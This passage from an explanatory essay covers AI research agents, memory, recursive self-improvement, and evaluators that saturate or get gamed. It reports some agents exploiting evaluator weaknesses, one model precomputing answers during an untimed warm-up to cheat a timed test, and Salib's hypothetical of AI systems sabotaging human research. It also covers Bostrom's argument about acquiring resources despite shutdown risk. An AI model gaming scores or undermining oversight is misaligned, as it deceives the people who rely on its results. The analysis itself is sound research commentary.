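Memory raised the average score of six of the seven models, by between 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi-K2.7-Code's average fell by 0.013, although its score rose on 17 tasks and fell on 10.

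In individual runs, memory could help or hurt an agent. On the sorting task, GPT-5.5 had learned that one method scored poorly and had moved on. Without its memory, it went straight back to that method. But on a cryptography task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had tried the stronger of two algorithms once, found it slow and abandoned it. The agent that remembered this stayed with the weaker algorithm, while the agent without that memory tried the stronger one again, implemented it correctly and overtook the agent that remembered.

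Like the alarm agent, DeepSeek mistakenly treated one weak test as conclusive. In another example, a GLM-5.2 agent that kept its memory continued refining the direction it had already chosen, while the fresh agent switched to a bolder version of the same idea and did clearly better. Li and colleagues describe the first agent's behaviour as anchoring to a local optimum.

These examples are single pairs of runs, so luck may account for part of the difference, but they show that erasing an agent's notes can free it from a failing approach. The averages cannot show how often this happens, because the experiment measured only the next version, and that favours an agent that carries on as before over one that tries something new. The fresh agent also inherited the old program, which could draw it back towards the old approach.

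The same study separately tested whether lessons from one task helped on others. After finishing a task, each model wrote a short file of lessons and used it on other tasks, 19 in total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093. Its lessons focused on checking the rules and undoing harmful changes, and its zero-scoring runs fell from 13 out of 57 to none.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell by 0.017 and LongCat-2.0's by 0.021, changes small enough to be due to chance. But some of the lessons clearly did harm. Claude Opus 4.7 had learned to save results for reuse, and it spent six rounds applying this to a task whose inputs rarely repeated. Gemini had learned a way to cheat. It computed an answer during the untimed warm-up and returned the stored copy in the timed test, which raised its score on that task without speeding up the computation.

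An agent's score also depends on what it keeps from an earlier project. For the three models that Li and colleagues tested both ways, a file of lessons raised the average score by 0.035, while access to the earlier project's complete files lowered it by 0.007.

### Better results on open questions

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) gives a more favourable picture. Du and Chung used Station, a simulated research community of six agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments, and publish papers for one another to read. A run lasts 300 rounds, and each agent takes one turn per round.

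Du and Chung gave AI agents three questions from published papers, without the findings or access to the web. The questions were whether a program trained on a box-pushing puzzle forms internal plans, whether a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure, and how recurrent neural networks, which process data step by step, keep track of time. Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 claims and counted how many the agents recovered with supporting evidence.

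For comparison, they gave the same questions to Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates work to others, and to AI Scientist-v2, which searches through a tree of possible experiments. The table shows the percentage of claims recovered, with a range for AI Scientist-v2 because they ran it with three different models:

| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
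| Plans in a puzzle-playing program | 75.8 | 6.1 | 6.1–19.2 |
| Structure in a language model's outputs | 70.4 | 33.3 | 32.4–37.0 |
| Time in recurrent networks | 41.9 | 6.7 | 0.0–11.1 |
| Average | 62.7 | 15.4 | 14.4–20.6 |

On the puzzle question, the two comparison systems seem to have committed early to measuring unsuitable things, which hampered their later experiments.

The Station agents also worked on two questions without a paper to rediscover. One was about errors that models make when describing images, and the other was about how a "teacher" model can pass on a preference, such as a liking for cats, to a "student" trained only on number sequences the teacher wrote. In one setting the transfer failed, and the agents investigated and found that adjusting only the student's earlier layers restored it. When Du and Chung repeated the test with other animals, this change raised the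 student's preference for eagles from 2.8 to 64.8 per cent.

This counts against the idea that current agents always get stuck on open questions, but the main test was easier than a shadow evaluation. Each of the three questions came from a paper that had already reported findings, and the agents received suitable materials for the experiments, including trained models for two of the questions. A report could also recover many of the findings without being good enough to publish. The puzzle paper, which Chung co-wrote, appeared in April 2025, so some of the models might have seen it in training.

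Station's lead over the other systems is too large for these reasons to explain, since all the systems received the same questions and materials. Station's lead does not come from producing more text either. After 100 rounds on the puzzle question, it had produced about as much output as Codex Multiagent-v2 and had already recovered 72.4 per cent of the claims. But the systems used different combinations of models, so the comparison does not show which part of Station's design made the difference.

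Station also reached a plateau. Its average recovery was 61.2 per cent after 100 rounds and 62.7 per cent after 300, so the last two thirds of each run added almost nothing by this measure. The agents also seem to have made few important discoveries that the measure missed. When one of the puzzle paper's authors rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, three quarters received only 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for dwelling on minor details.

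The original paper on recurrent networks explained how the networks forget. The agents often tried to improve memory performance instead, which gave them a clear score to raise. Du and Chung compare this to searching under a streetlight because the light is better there.

New ideas were rare in the tasks with automatic scores. Li and colleagues examined 252 solutions, the best of three for each model and task, and judged only three to be novel. Another 111 combined several known techniques, and 16 exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. One of the novel solutions, from Kimi-K2.7-Code, predicted the next frame of a video by estimating motion in the picture.

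The true number could be somewhat higher, because the researchers checked by hand only the solutions that Claude Opus 4.8 had labelled novel. The count is also weak evidence of whether the agents were stuck, because the evaluators rewarded performance, and a combination of known techniques may have been the best way to achieve it.

### Asking agents to reconsider

If an agent notices problems without acting on them, a regular prompt to reconsider might help. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the instructions and software around LongCat-2.0 over four rounds. One addition was a prompt, after every five saved versions, to check whether progress had stalled and try a larger change if it had. On one task, the agent then stopped refining its Python program and rewrote it in C, a faster language. Its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

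The revised set-up raised average scores by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop it and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, but brought no clear gain on unrelated tasks. It included other new rules, such as restoring the best version before finishing, so the prompt to reconsider may account for only part of the improvement.

Station has two mechanisms of this kind. One agent acts as a Supervisor and holds the others to their chosen directions for at least 60 rounds. Every 50 rounds, each agent must also review its own record from the viewpoint of an outside expert. GPT-5.5 writes all these reviews, whichever model the agent normally uses. In some of the review prompts, the agent is asked whether it is switching direction after a few failed experiments or endlessly analysing a method that does not work.

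When Du and Chung removed both mechanisms, recovery on the puzzle question fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent, and the average time agents spent on each project fell from 67.0 to 55.5 rounds. The biggest loss was in findings that required several steps, where an agent had to locate the program's plans and then alter them to change its behaviour.

Du and Chung removed the two mechanisms together, so their experiment does not show whether the reviews helped. After 71.7 per cent of the 92 reviews, the agents deepened or checked their existing line of work. The reviews may have encouraged this, but the agents had little choice because the Supervisor rejected almost every early request to change direction. Du and Chung do not report how many changes of direction came too early or too late.

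One review reportedly did bring an agent back to the main question. The agent had been studying how the puzzle program keeps track of walls, which had little to do with planning. After the review, it applied the same method to the boxes that the program has to move.

The prompt for LongCat-2.0 encouraged larger changes, whereas Station's Supervisor prevented them. Each approach may suit a different kind of task. When an evaluator gives a reliable score, several versions without improvement are reasonable evidence of a plateau. One failed experiment on an open question is much weaker evidence, and an agent that moves on immediately will miss anything that takes several steps to find. The alarm agent could have benefited from both kinds of help, since it discarded six ideas in fourteen hours and then kept to one conclusion for more than five days.

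## Whether an AI that improves itself could stall

The alarm agent stuck to one conclusion for five days, but its graders could see what was wrong with the paper. If AI systems design their own successors with little human help, there may be nobody outside the process who can spot such errors.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build one better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But a machine can be a better designer than any person and still be unable to find a design better than its own.

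### Searching from inside one design

A system that improves itself searches for a better design using the concepts and search habits that its current design gives it. It cannot examine every possibility, so to search efficiently it must rule out most of them early, on little evidence. Suppose it is good at refining one kind of neural network. It will predict the results of changes to those networks most accurately, so most of its successes will come from them, and its successors will learn from those successes. They could perfect that kind of network without ever building a better kind of system.

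As in the search for programs, a new kind of design is likely to do badly at first. If one proposal in a thousand is a new kind of design, and one in a hundred of those beats the current system on its first test, a search that keeps only winners needs about 100,000 proposals to adopt one. Keeping an archive of weaker designs, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, reduces this problem but does not help with designs the system never proposes.

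A system might still infer that it has a blind spot. Urbain Le Verrier used disturbances in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within one degree of it. An AI system might similarly notice that its predictions about new designs fail in a consistent pattern, and conclude that its concepts leave something out.

But Le Verrier later tried the same reasoning on Mercury, whose orbit also departed from prediction. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, and astronomers looked for it for decades, but it did not exist. The error was in Newton's theory of gravity. Le Verrier had correctly detected that something was missing, but his concepts led him to search for the wrong thing. Astronomy did escape this mistake, but only after 56 years, when Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the orbit in 1915.

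### A search that widens as it succeeds

Unlike the hill climber in fog, a system that improves itself gets better at searching. Each success may let it examine more designs, including some beyond the valley that stopped it before. The blogger niplav turned this idea into a program in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*.

The program creates a grid in which each point stands for a possible AI design and has a number for how good that design is. The AI starts at a random point. Each round then has three steps:

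1. The AI's resources grow by 0.1 per cent. Its intelligence is its design's number multiplied by its resources.
2. It compares its point with the adjacent ones along each axis and moves to the best.
3. It examines every point in a box around its position and moves to the best of those. In the published code, the number of points in the box grows roughly with the square of the AI's intelligence.

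A simplified version works on the line of thirteen positions. The climber can see as far in each direction as its height multiplied by its resources, rounded down. At position 2, where its height is 5, it sees five positions to the right and finds nothing higher. After 337 rounds its resources have grown by 40 per cent and it can see seven positions, which takes in position 9, where the height is 7. It jumps there, climbs to position 10, and can now see the whole line.

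niplav ran the full model on 14 grids, once each, for 2,048 rounds. In nine runs the AI made at least one sudden jump after the first round, and in one of them the second jump made it about 16 times more intelligent. The other five runs had no such jumps.

Once the box contains nothing better, only growth in resources can enlarge it, and this growth comes from outside. Resources grow by a factor of about 7.7 over a full run. Without that growth, the climber on the line would stay at position 2 forever, so the model does not show that intelligence alone is enough to escape.

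Other assumptions also make escape easier. The AI examines every design in the box without using any resources and learns its exact value. These values come from a method for generating artificial mountain ranges, so neighbouring designs have similar values, whereas niplav expects most real designs to be worthless and a few to be excellent. The largest grid had only 43 million points.

The effect of greater intelligence also depends on the number of dimensions. By the published formula, a tenfold rise in intelligence lets the AI examine a hundred times as many points. That makes the box a hundred times as wide in one dimension, 2.5 times as wide in five dimensions, and less than 5 per cent wider in a hundred dimensions. A design with many parts that can vary independently has many dimensions, so greater intelligence would soon widen this kind of search very little. niplav later commented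 that they no longer endorsed the post very much.

### Evolution and planning

A capable designer could work out what a distant design should look like and build it directly, without checking every possible design. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky (2007) contrasts this ability with natural selection, which favours a change only if it helps the animals that carry it now.

Suppose gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While 1 per cent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent, and its chance of spreading through the population is about 0.1 per cent. In practice A has to spread first, because of some advantage it gives without B. Even a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. A programmer, by contrast, can design a hundred interdependent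 parts in an afternoon, making each one to fit others that do not exist yet.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve illustrates this contrast. It connects the brain to the voice box, but on the left side it runs down into the chest, passes under the main artery from the heart and comes back up the neck. In a giraffe, the detour is more than four metres long. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a fairly direct route past an artery of the gills. As necks lengthened and the heart moved further from the head, the artery held the nerve in place and the nerve grew longer. Each extra millimetre did little harm, while a direct route would have required rearranging the embryo.

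In fewer than one person in a hundred, the nerve on the right side runs directly to the voice box and works normally. But this happens only when a nearby artery has also developed in an unusual position, which sometimes makes swallowing difficult. An engineer redesigning the body could reroute the nerve without moving the artery.

The other well-known case supports the contrast less. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same strain. He fed them a little glucose in a liquid that also contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, or some fifteen years, one population began to feed on the citrate. None of the other eleven has done so in more than 70,000 generations.

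Zachary Blount, Lenski and a colleague went back to frozen samples to find out why the ability to use citrate had taken so long to evolve. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples evolved the ability again, so an earlier mutation must have made the final step possible. In 2015 Erik Quandt and colleagues identified one mutation that had helped. It had spread because it improved growth on acetate, a waste product of the bacteria, not because it would later help them use citrate.

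The obstacle to using citrate was also smaller than it looked. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues kept *E. coli* for longer periods with citrate as the main food left, and obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some within as few as 12 generations. A search that seems stuck for thousands of generations may need only a different reward to make progress.

These cases support Yudkowsky's claim that a planner can make changes that natural selection cannot make, or makes only by luck. But how far a planner can jump depends on how well it can predict the result, and even experts predict the results of AI designs badly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. If finding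 the best design is NP-hard, no planner can be sure of finding it quickly.

Evolution may also be a poor guide to AI development in general. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution adjusts learning processes that each start from scratch and disappear when the animal dies. Developers do not train AI systems that way. Pope uses this difference to argue against expecting a sudden leap in AI abilities, but it also weakens the inference that AI systems will get trapped because animals did.

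### Slowing down without being stuck

Progress can also fade without the system reaching a local optimum. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to a system's ability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, so the total never exceeds 20. Each round still finds an improvement, which means the system is never at a local optimum.

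An AI that improves itself may also reach a ceiling. The forum post *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of a program that runs at 25 per cent of the highest possible efficiency. Its efficiency can double only twice, after which the program is at the global optimum for that measure.

The curve flattens in all three situations, but more effort and new approaches affect each one differently. With diminishing returns, more effort still brings some improvement. At a local optimum, more effort of the same kind brings none, but a new approach may bring a lot. At a ceiling, neither more effort nor a new approach brings any improvement.

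The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows how much work and money continued improvement can take. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive steps made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4 per cent per step. The research organisation METR estimated that each 1 per cent of speed took people about 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500, and that most of the time went into ideas that failed.

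METR then had six AI models start from a highly optimised version from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. At the human rate of progress, that budget would have bought an improvement of about 4 per cent, so the models may not have done much worse than people would have.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. When it stops, there may be plenty of fruit higher up that a taller robot could pick. When the robot stops therefore depends on its reach as well as on what is left on the tree.

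### How strong the feedback loop is

Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* mentions a common comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, which grows as long as each atom that splits causes, on average, more than one other to split.

Cunningham and his co-authors make the comparison precise. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability. Let E be the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when A rises by 1 per cent, with the number of researchers and computers held fixed. If E is above 1, the growth rate of A keeps rising, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If E is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. If E is below 1, the growth rate falls.

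Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A^E per year. If E is 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last, but A still reaches 36 after ten years. If E is 1.5, each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the last, and the formula gives an infinite value after two years. No real system could reach an infinite value, so E would have to fall at some point.

According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 that a process able to improve other processes would either flatline or explode when turned on itself, and that progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely. The example with an E of 0.5 does neither, because it keeps slowing down but never stops. The same is true of any constant E between 0 and 1.

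Philosophers have argued from much weaker evidence about how strong the self-improvement loop is likely to be. Chalmers relies on the claim that a rise in intelligence brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, Chalmers supports this with the example of Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person helped to produce the computer. Thorstad replies that the example shows large returns at one point in history, whereas an intelligence explosion needs them to continue over a long range.

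Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the self-improvement loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that raising the score by one point requires about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

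To see how close AI is to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume the older model did not speed up research at all. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham's team thinks the fourfold figure is too high.

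The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. They take the threefold yearly gain in efficiency from a 2024 study, but also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold for all stages of training together. With that figure, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, so a loop of 9 per cent would sustain itself. But if research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher than they calculate. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

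The self-improvement loop is probably getting stronger, but much of the evidence comes from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the amount of code each of the company's engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions in AI research than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025.

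OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Code written and money spent measure how much people use AI, but AI can improve itself only through the discoveries that result, which these figures don't count.

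### When only part of the work speeds up

The loop could exceed the threshold for a while and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that take 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Cutting that one to 5 hours reduces the total from 100 hours to 55. Cutting it to half an hour reduces the total to 50.5, and the total can't fall below 50 however fast that process becomes. The system would then need to speed up the other process, which may be the kind of work it does badly.

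They consider a similar split between abilities. AI systems might become very good at research whose results a program can check quickly, such as making code run faster, without getting better at inventing new ways to learn. This would be a milder version of the design-lock argument, in which the available tests determine how successive systems develop. They add that a system pursuing benchmark scores could escape this by happening to discover a much better learning method, just as Lenski's bacteria gained a useful mutation while adapting to acetate.

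Progress may also have to wait for hardware. Some algorithms bring large gains only in very large training runs, so a system could find an excellent algorithm but gain little from it until its developers had built more computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a second delay, the time it takes for a more capable model to make research more productive. If that delay is long, a strong self-improvement loop could look stalled for some time.

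### An AI that declines to improve itself

A system might also find a better design but not build it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that a capable AI would have the same reason as people do to avoid creating a more powerful system, which is that the new system might pursue different goals and be impossible to stop. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a system with goals would act.

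Copying the objective into the successor would not solve the problem. If an AI's objective rewards only the paper clips that it makes itself, a copy of that objective would reward the successor only for the successor's own paper clips, and the two would compete for metal.

Even a shared objective might not be enough, because training can produce goals that differ from the objective. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required keys. Chests always outnumbered keys during training. When the researchers reversed this, the AI kept collecting keys it could not use. In Salib's example, an AI trained to make paper clips ends up valuing the bending of metal. Its successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value that instead. The successor is better at the original objective but disastrous for the first AI's goal of bending metal.

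An AI's conduct would then depend on the order in which it gained three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and ensuring that a successor shares its goals. Salib examines all six possible orders and considers this one by far the most likely. Recognising the risk is easiest, since most people can understand it. Improving AI is harder, and nobody has yet solved the problem of giving a powerful system the intended goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human ability until AI systems solve that problem, at least if the choice is left to them.

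The argument depends on the AI being unwilling to gamble. Suppose an AI can achieve 1 unit of value by its own goals, and a successor could achieve 100 units if it shared those goals but none if it didn't. If there is a 5 per cent chance that it shares them, the successor is worth 5 units on average, so an AI that maximises average value would create it. The AI would not do so if the chance were half a per cent, because the successor would then be worth only half a unit on average. An AI could also choose safer improvements, such as faster hardware, although Salib thinks even a large increase in speed might change its goals.

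Another difficulty is that an AI that holds back may be overtaken by one that does not. Salib replies that AI systems could cooperate better than people do, for example by showing each other their code, and that there might be only a few of them at first. They might even sabotage human research to stop more powerful systems from being created. But if developers keep control of their systems, the developers will decide whether to build the next model.

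The fact that AI already contributes to AI research is only weak evidence against Salib. Today's systems mostly do this work because people assign it, and he explicitly excludes tools that people use to improve AI.

### Several laboratories, or one method

The design-lock argument is about a single line of systems. If five laboratories worked independently and each had a 50 per cent chance of reaching a dead end, the chance of all five reaching one would be about 3 per cent. If they all used the same method, the chance could be as high as 50 per cent.

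The history of the field gives some reason for optimism. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a web page, lists several obstacles that researchers overcame with new designs. For example, computers struggled for decades to tell a cat from a car in a photograph, until 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet did far better than earlier programs. Most computer vision researchers had been using other methods, so the advance depended on a minority who had kept working on an approach that looked worse. The page adds that there were six times as many research teams in 2025 as in 2012. However, we can't tell from the obstacles already overcome how many remain.

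Having more teams also helps less if they all explore similar designs. The leading laboratories now train broadly similar neural networks on much of the same text, run them on similar chips and hire one another's staff. Competition may make them more alike, because a laboratory risks falling behind if it spends two years on a design that starts out worse. Even different designs can share a weakness, as the Go programs did.

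If AI systems stalled, human researchers could supply the missing idea, but only if the researchers were still exploring approaches of their own. A laboratory that had let its AI systems choose its research directions would have less of this protection.

### What would count against each view

The views predict different things, and some outcomes would be hard for each to explain:

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
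|---|---|---|
| A line of systems gets locked into its design | Progress stops despite more effort, until an outsider's idea restarts it | AI systems repeatedly invent and adopt fundamentally different designs on their own |
| Stronger search escapes | Stalls become shorter as systems become more capable | A highly capable system stays stuck for years although a better design was affordable to test |
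| Returns diminish | With fixed staff and computers, each doubling takes longer | With fixed staff and computers, doublings keep coming as fast as before, or faster |
| The loop sustains itself | With fixed staff and computers, growth speeds up | Growth slows as soon as staff and computers stop increasing |
| AI declines to improve itself | Capable systems that are free to choose delay building successors | Such systems build successors whose goals they cannot check |

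None of these tests is easy at present. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows more than threefold a year and that the staff of leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold. With inputs growing this fast, progress could be rapid even if the loop is weak, which could hide the fact that a line of systems would stall on its own. They suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation, or publish how much of each they use. Either would help separate the AI's contribution from that of the extra staff and chips.

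## What an AI does when its objective can be raised no further

An AI system may also stop improving because it already has a perfect score. *When Self-Improvement Saturates* (Bob, 2026) describes a program that proposed changes to gptme, an AI assistant for programmers. The program tested each new version on a benchmark and kept only those that scored higher. On 18 March gptme reached 1.000, the highest possible score. The program carried on for 11 days and made 35 more attempts, none of which could score higher.

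The program had reached a global optimum of its objective, which was provable because no score on the benchmark can exceed 1.000. But it had no rule for stopping there or looking for another test. Bob eventually noticed the rejections in the logs and wrote a harder benchmark.

### When the test stops telling agents apart

A test can stop being useful before any agent gets full marks. Suppose agent A fails 2 per cent of a certain kind of task and agent B fails 1 per cent. On a test of 100 such tasks, B outscores A only about 61 per cent of the time. If the tasks were harder, so that A failed 60 per cent and B failed 30 per cent, B would almost always score higher.

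Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluator*, report that their self-improving agents stalled in this way when the evaluation stayed fixed. Once the agents were strong enough, they all looked about equally good. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Alex Iacob says that a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". That is slightly too strong, because an agent can gain an unmeasured ability by accident, but the search cannot select for that ability.

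Their remedy is to improve the evaluator along with the agents. They named it after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, set out the method in full. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of agents that rewrite their own code. Some of these agents do a task, such as writing papers, and others evaluate the results. The search then alternates between two stages:

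1. For a fixed period, the evaluator stays the same while the agents change and the system scores them.
2. At a checkpoint, the system compares the current evaluator with newer ones on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. If a newer one does better by a cautious estimate, it takes over, and the system erases every score that the old evaluator gave.

Erasing the scores was essential. When the researchers kept the old scores in a control experiment, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents. But erasure adds work, because the system has to score old agents again. If it could change evaluators after each of 1,000 evaluations, it might have to redo as many as 500,500. With checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 evaluations, it would have to redo at most 1,023.

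### What a moving evaluator achieved

The clearest gain was in writing scientific papers, where no program can check the result. Four automated reviewers accepted, on average, 38.8 per cent of the papers from a Red Queen writer and 21.8 per cent of those from a writer developed with a fixed evaluator at similar cost. One reviewer came from the Red Queen system, but the advantage remains when it is excluded, with averages of 42.0 and 25.7 per cent.

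However, the reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 2 per cent of the Red Queen writer's papers and another 81 per cent. No human expert read the papers, so it is hard to know how much better they were. The best writer, found after about five times as much search, reached 40.5 per cent. That gain of only 1.7 points is less than the margin of error, so this search may have been levelling off too.

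On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, the Red Queen agent scored 82.1 per cent and the agent from the fixed-evaluator search scored 75.0 per cent. The gain came from adding an AI reviewer's opinion of the code to the test results. Scores still had plenty of room to rise, so this was not an escape from a perfect score.

For mathematical proofs, the two kinds of search did equally well at first, with an average mark of 3.73 out of 7. After a longer search, the best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system. The hand-designed system earned full marks more often, on 55.0 per cent of its proofs compared with 48.3 per cent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

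The method also shifts the limit on improvement without removing it. Suppose the anchor has 200 examples and the system replaces its evaluator only when a new one judges more of them correctly. Each replacement adds at least one correct judgement, so there can be at most 200 replacements. An evaluator that judged every example correctly would never be replaced, even if it was poor at judging agents more advanced than those in the examples. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding objectives on top of the anchor.

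They tried one such addition because evaluators from the fixed search had accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as papers written by people. Each time the system replaced an evaluator, it collected the AI-written papers that evaluator had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting evaluator accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and still agreed with the known answers 80 per cent of the time. But it had become too strict overall, accepting only 32 per cent of papers in a set where the right share was 50 per cent.

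### High scores for the wrong reasons

The lenient reviewers show that an optimum of the score need not be an optimum of what the score is meant to measure. If a reviewer favours machine-written text, an AI writer can raise its acceptance rate without writing better papers. A search that keeps whatever scores higher will select for text that appeals to this bias as well as for any quality.

Agents sometimes exploit such faults directly, as a few did in the tests by Li, Yang and colleagues. Iacob and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mohammad Beigi and colleagues, in which models learned a general skill of exploiting gaps in their scoring and adapted it when the evaluator changed. If that holds widely, replacing the evaluator will stop the exploitation only if the new one is better in the places where agents look for faults.

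Faults in the scoring matter most when an agent's score is already near its maximum. While improvement is still easy, the agent can raise its score by doing the task better. Once that becomes difficult, exploiting those faults may be the only way left to raise it.

### Why a finished task might not be the end

When Bob's program stopped making progress, it only used up its daily allowance of computation. A more capable system with a finite task might try to gain more resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), with examples such as an AI that has to make exactly one million paper clips.

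Suppose an AI has to make a set number of paper clips, and success is worth 1 and failure 0. It has made them but might have miscounted, so it puts the probability of success at 99.9 per cent. Extra cameras and computers would raise this to 99.91 per cent. Expected value here equals the probability of success, so it would rise from 0.999 to 0.9991. If the equipment is free, an AI that maximises expected value will acquire it.

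An AI that maximises the probability that it has completed a finite task can keep raising that probability by checking its work. If each check halves the remaining doubt, ten checks reduce it from one in a thousand to about one in a million, and ten more to about one in a billion. The doubt never reaches zero, so another check always has some value.

Much depends on whether taking the resources has any downside for the AI. Taking them would lower the expected value of its objective if doing so added more than 0.01 percentage points to the chance that people would switch the AI off before it finished. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI so powerful that nobody could stop it, or for resources that nobody would miss.

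Bostrom's argument also assumes that the AI compares all its options by expected value and acts on even the smallest difference. Current agents do not behave like this. The two research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested finished early and left most of their budget unspent, although their own reviewer had never recommended accepting their papers. High ability alone therefore does not produce the behaviour Bostrom describes, though this doesn't refute his argument, which is about a different kind of system.

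### Asking for less than the maximum

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop an AI from pursuing such tiny gains. Each leaves it short of the global optimum by design.

One is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough. The AI might accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. In the paper-clip example it could stop at once, since 99.9 per cent is above the threshold.

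But a plan to take over every factory in the country might also have at least a 95 per cent chance of success. The rule permits the modest plan but gives the AI no reason to prefer it. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2011 that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser would be very likely to pass the threshold. Whether this happens depends on which acceptable plan the AI finds first. A search that begins with ordinary plans would usually be safe, but only because it considered those plans first.

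A second proposal is to penalise the AI for effort. Suppose success scores 1, each check carries a penalty of 0.00001, and the AI starts with a doubt of 0.001 about whether it has succeeded. If each check halves the remaining doubt, the first is worth 0.0005, the sixth about 0.000016 and the seventh about 0.000008. The AI stops after six checks because the seventh is worth less than its penalty.

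Even a very small penalty on effort stops an AI from endlessly checking that it has met its objective, but someone has to define effort. If the penalty covers only the AI's own computation, the AI could get people or other programs to do the work. If it covers every effect on the world, almost any useful action incurs a large penalty. An AI might also put a lot of effort into keeping its measured effort low. The penalty is part of the objective, so a capable optimiser can exploit faults in it just as it can exploit faults in a score.

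Jessica Taylor proposed a third method, quantilisation, in 2016. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as how a typical person would do the job. A quantiliser ranks these actions by expected value and picks at random from the best fraction q of the distribution. With q at 1 per cent, this is roughly like choosing the best of a hundred ordinary attempts.

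Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If a typical person would take a disastrous action once in a million times, a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent takes it at most once in 10,000 times. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are disastrous.

But the protection weakens as the AI performs better. With q at one in 100,000, the limit on the chance of a disastrous action rises to one in ten. The worst case is quite plausible, because an action that exploits a fault in the score may rank near the top. Small risks also add up over many decisions. An AI that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

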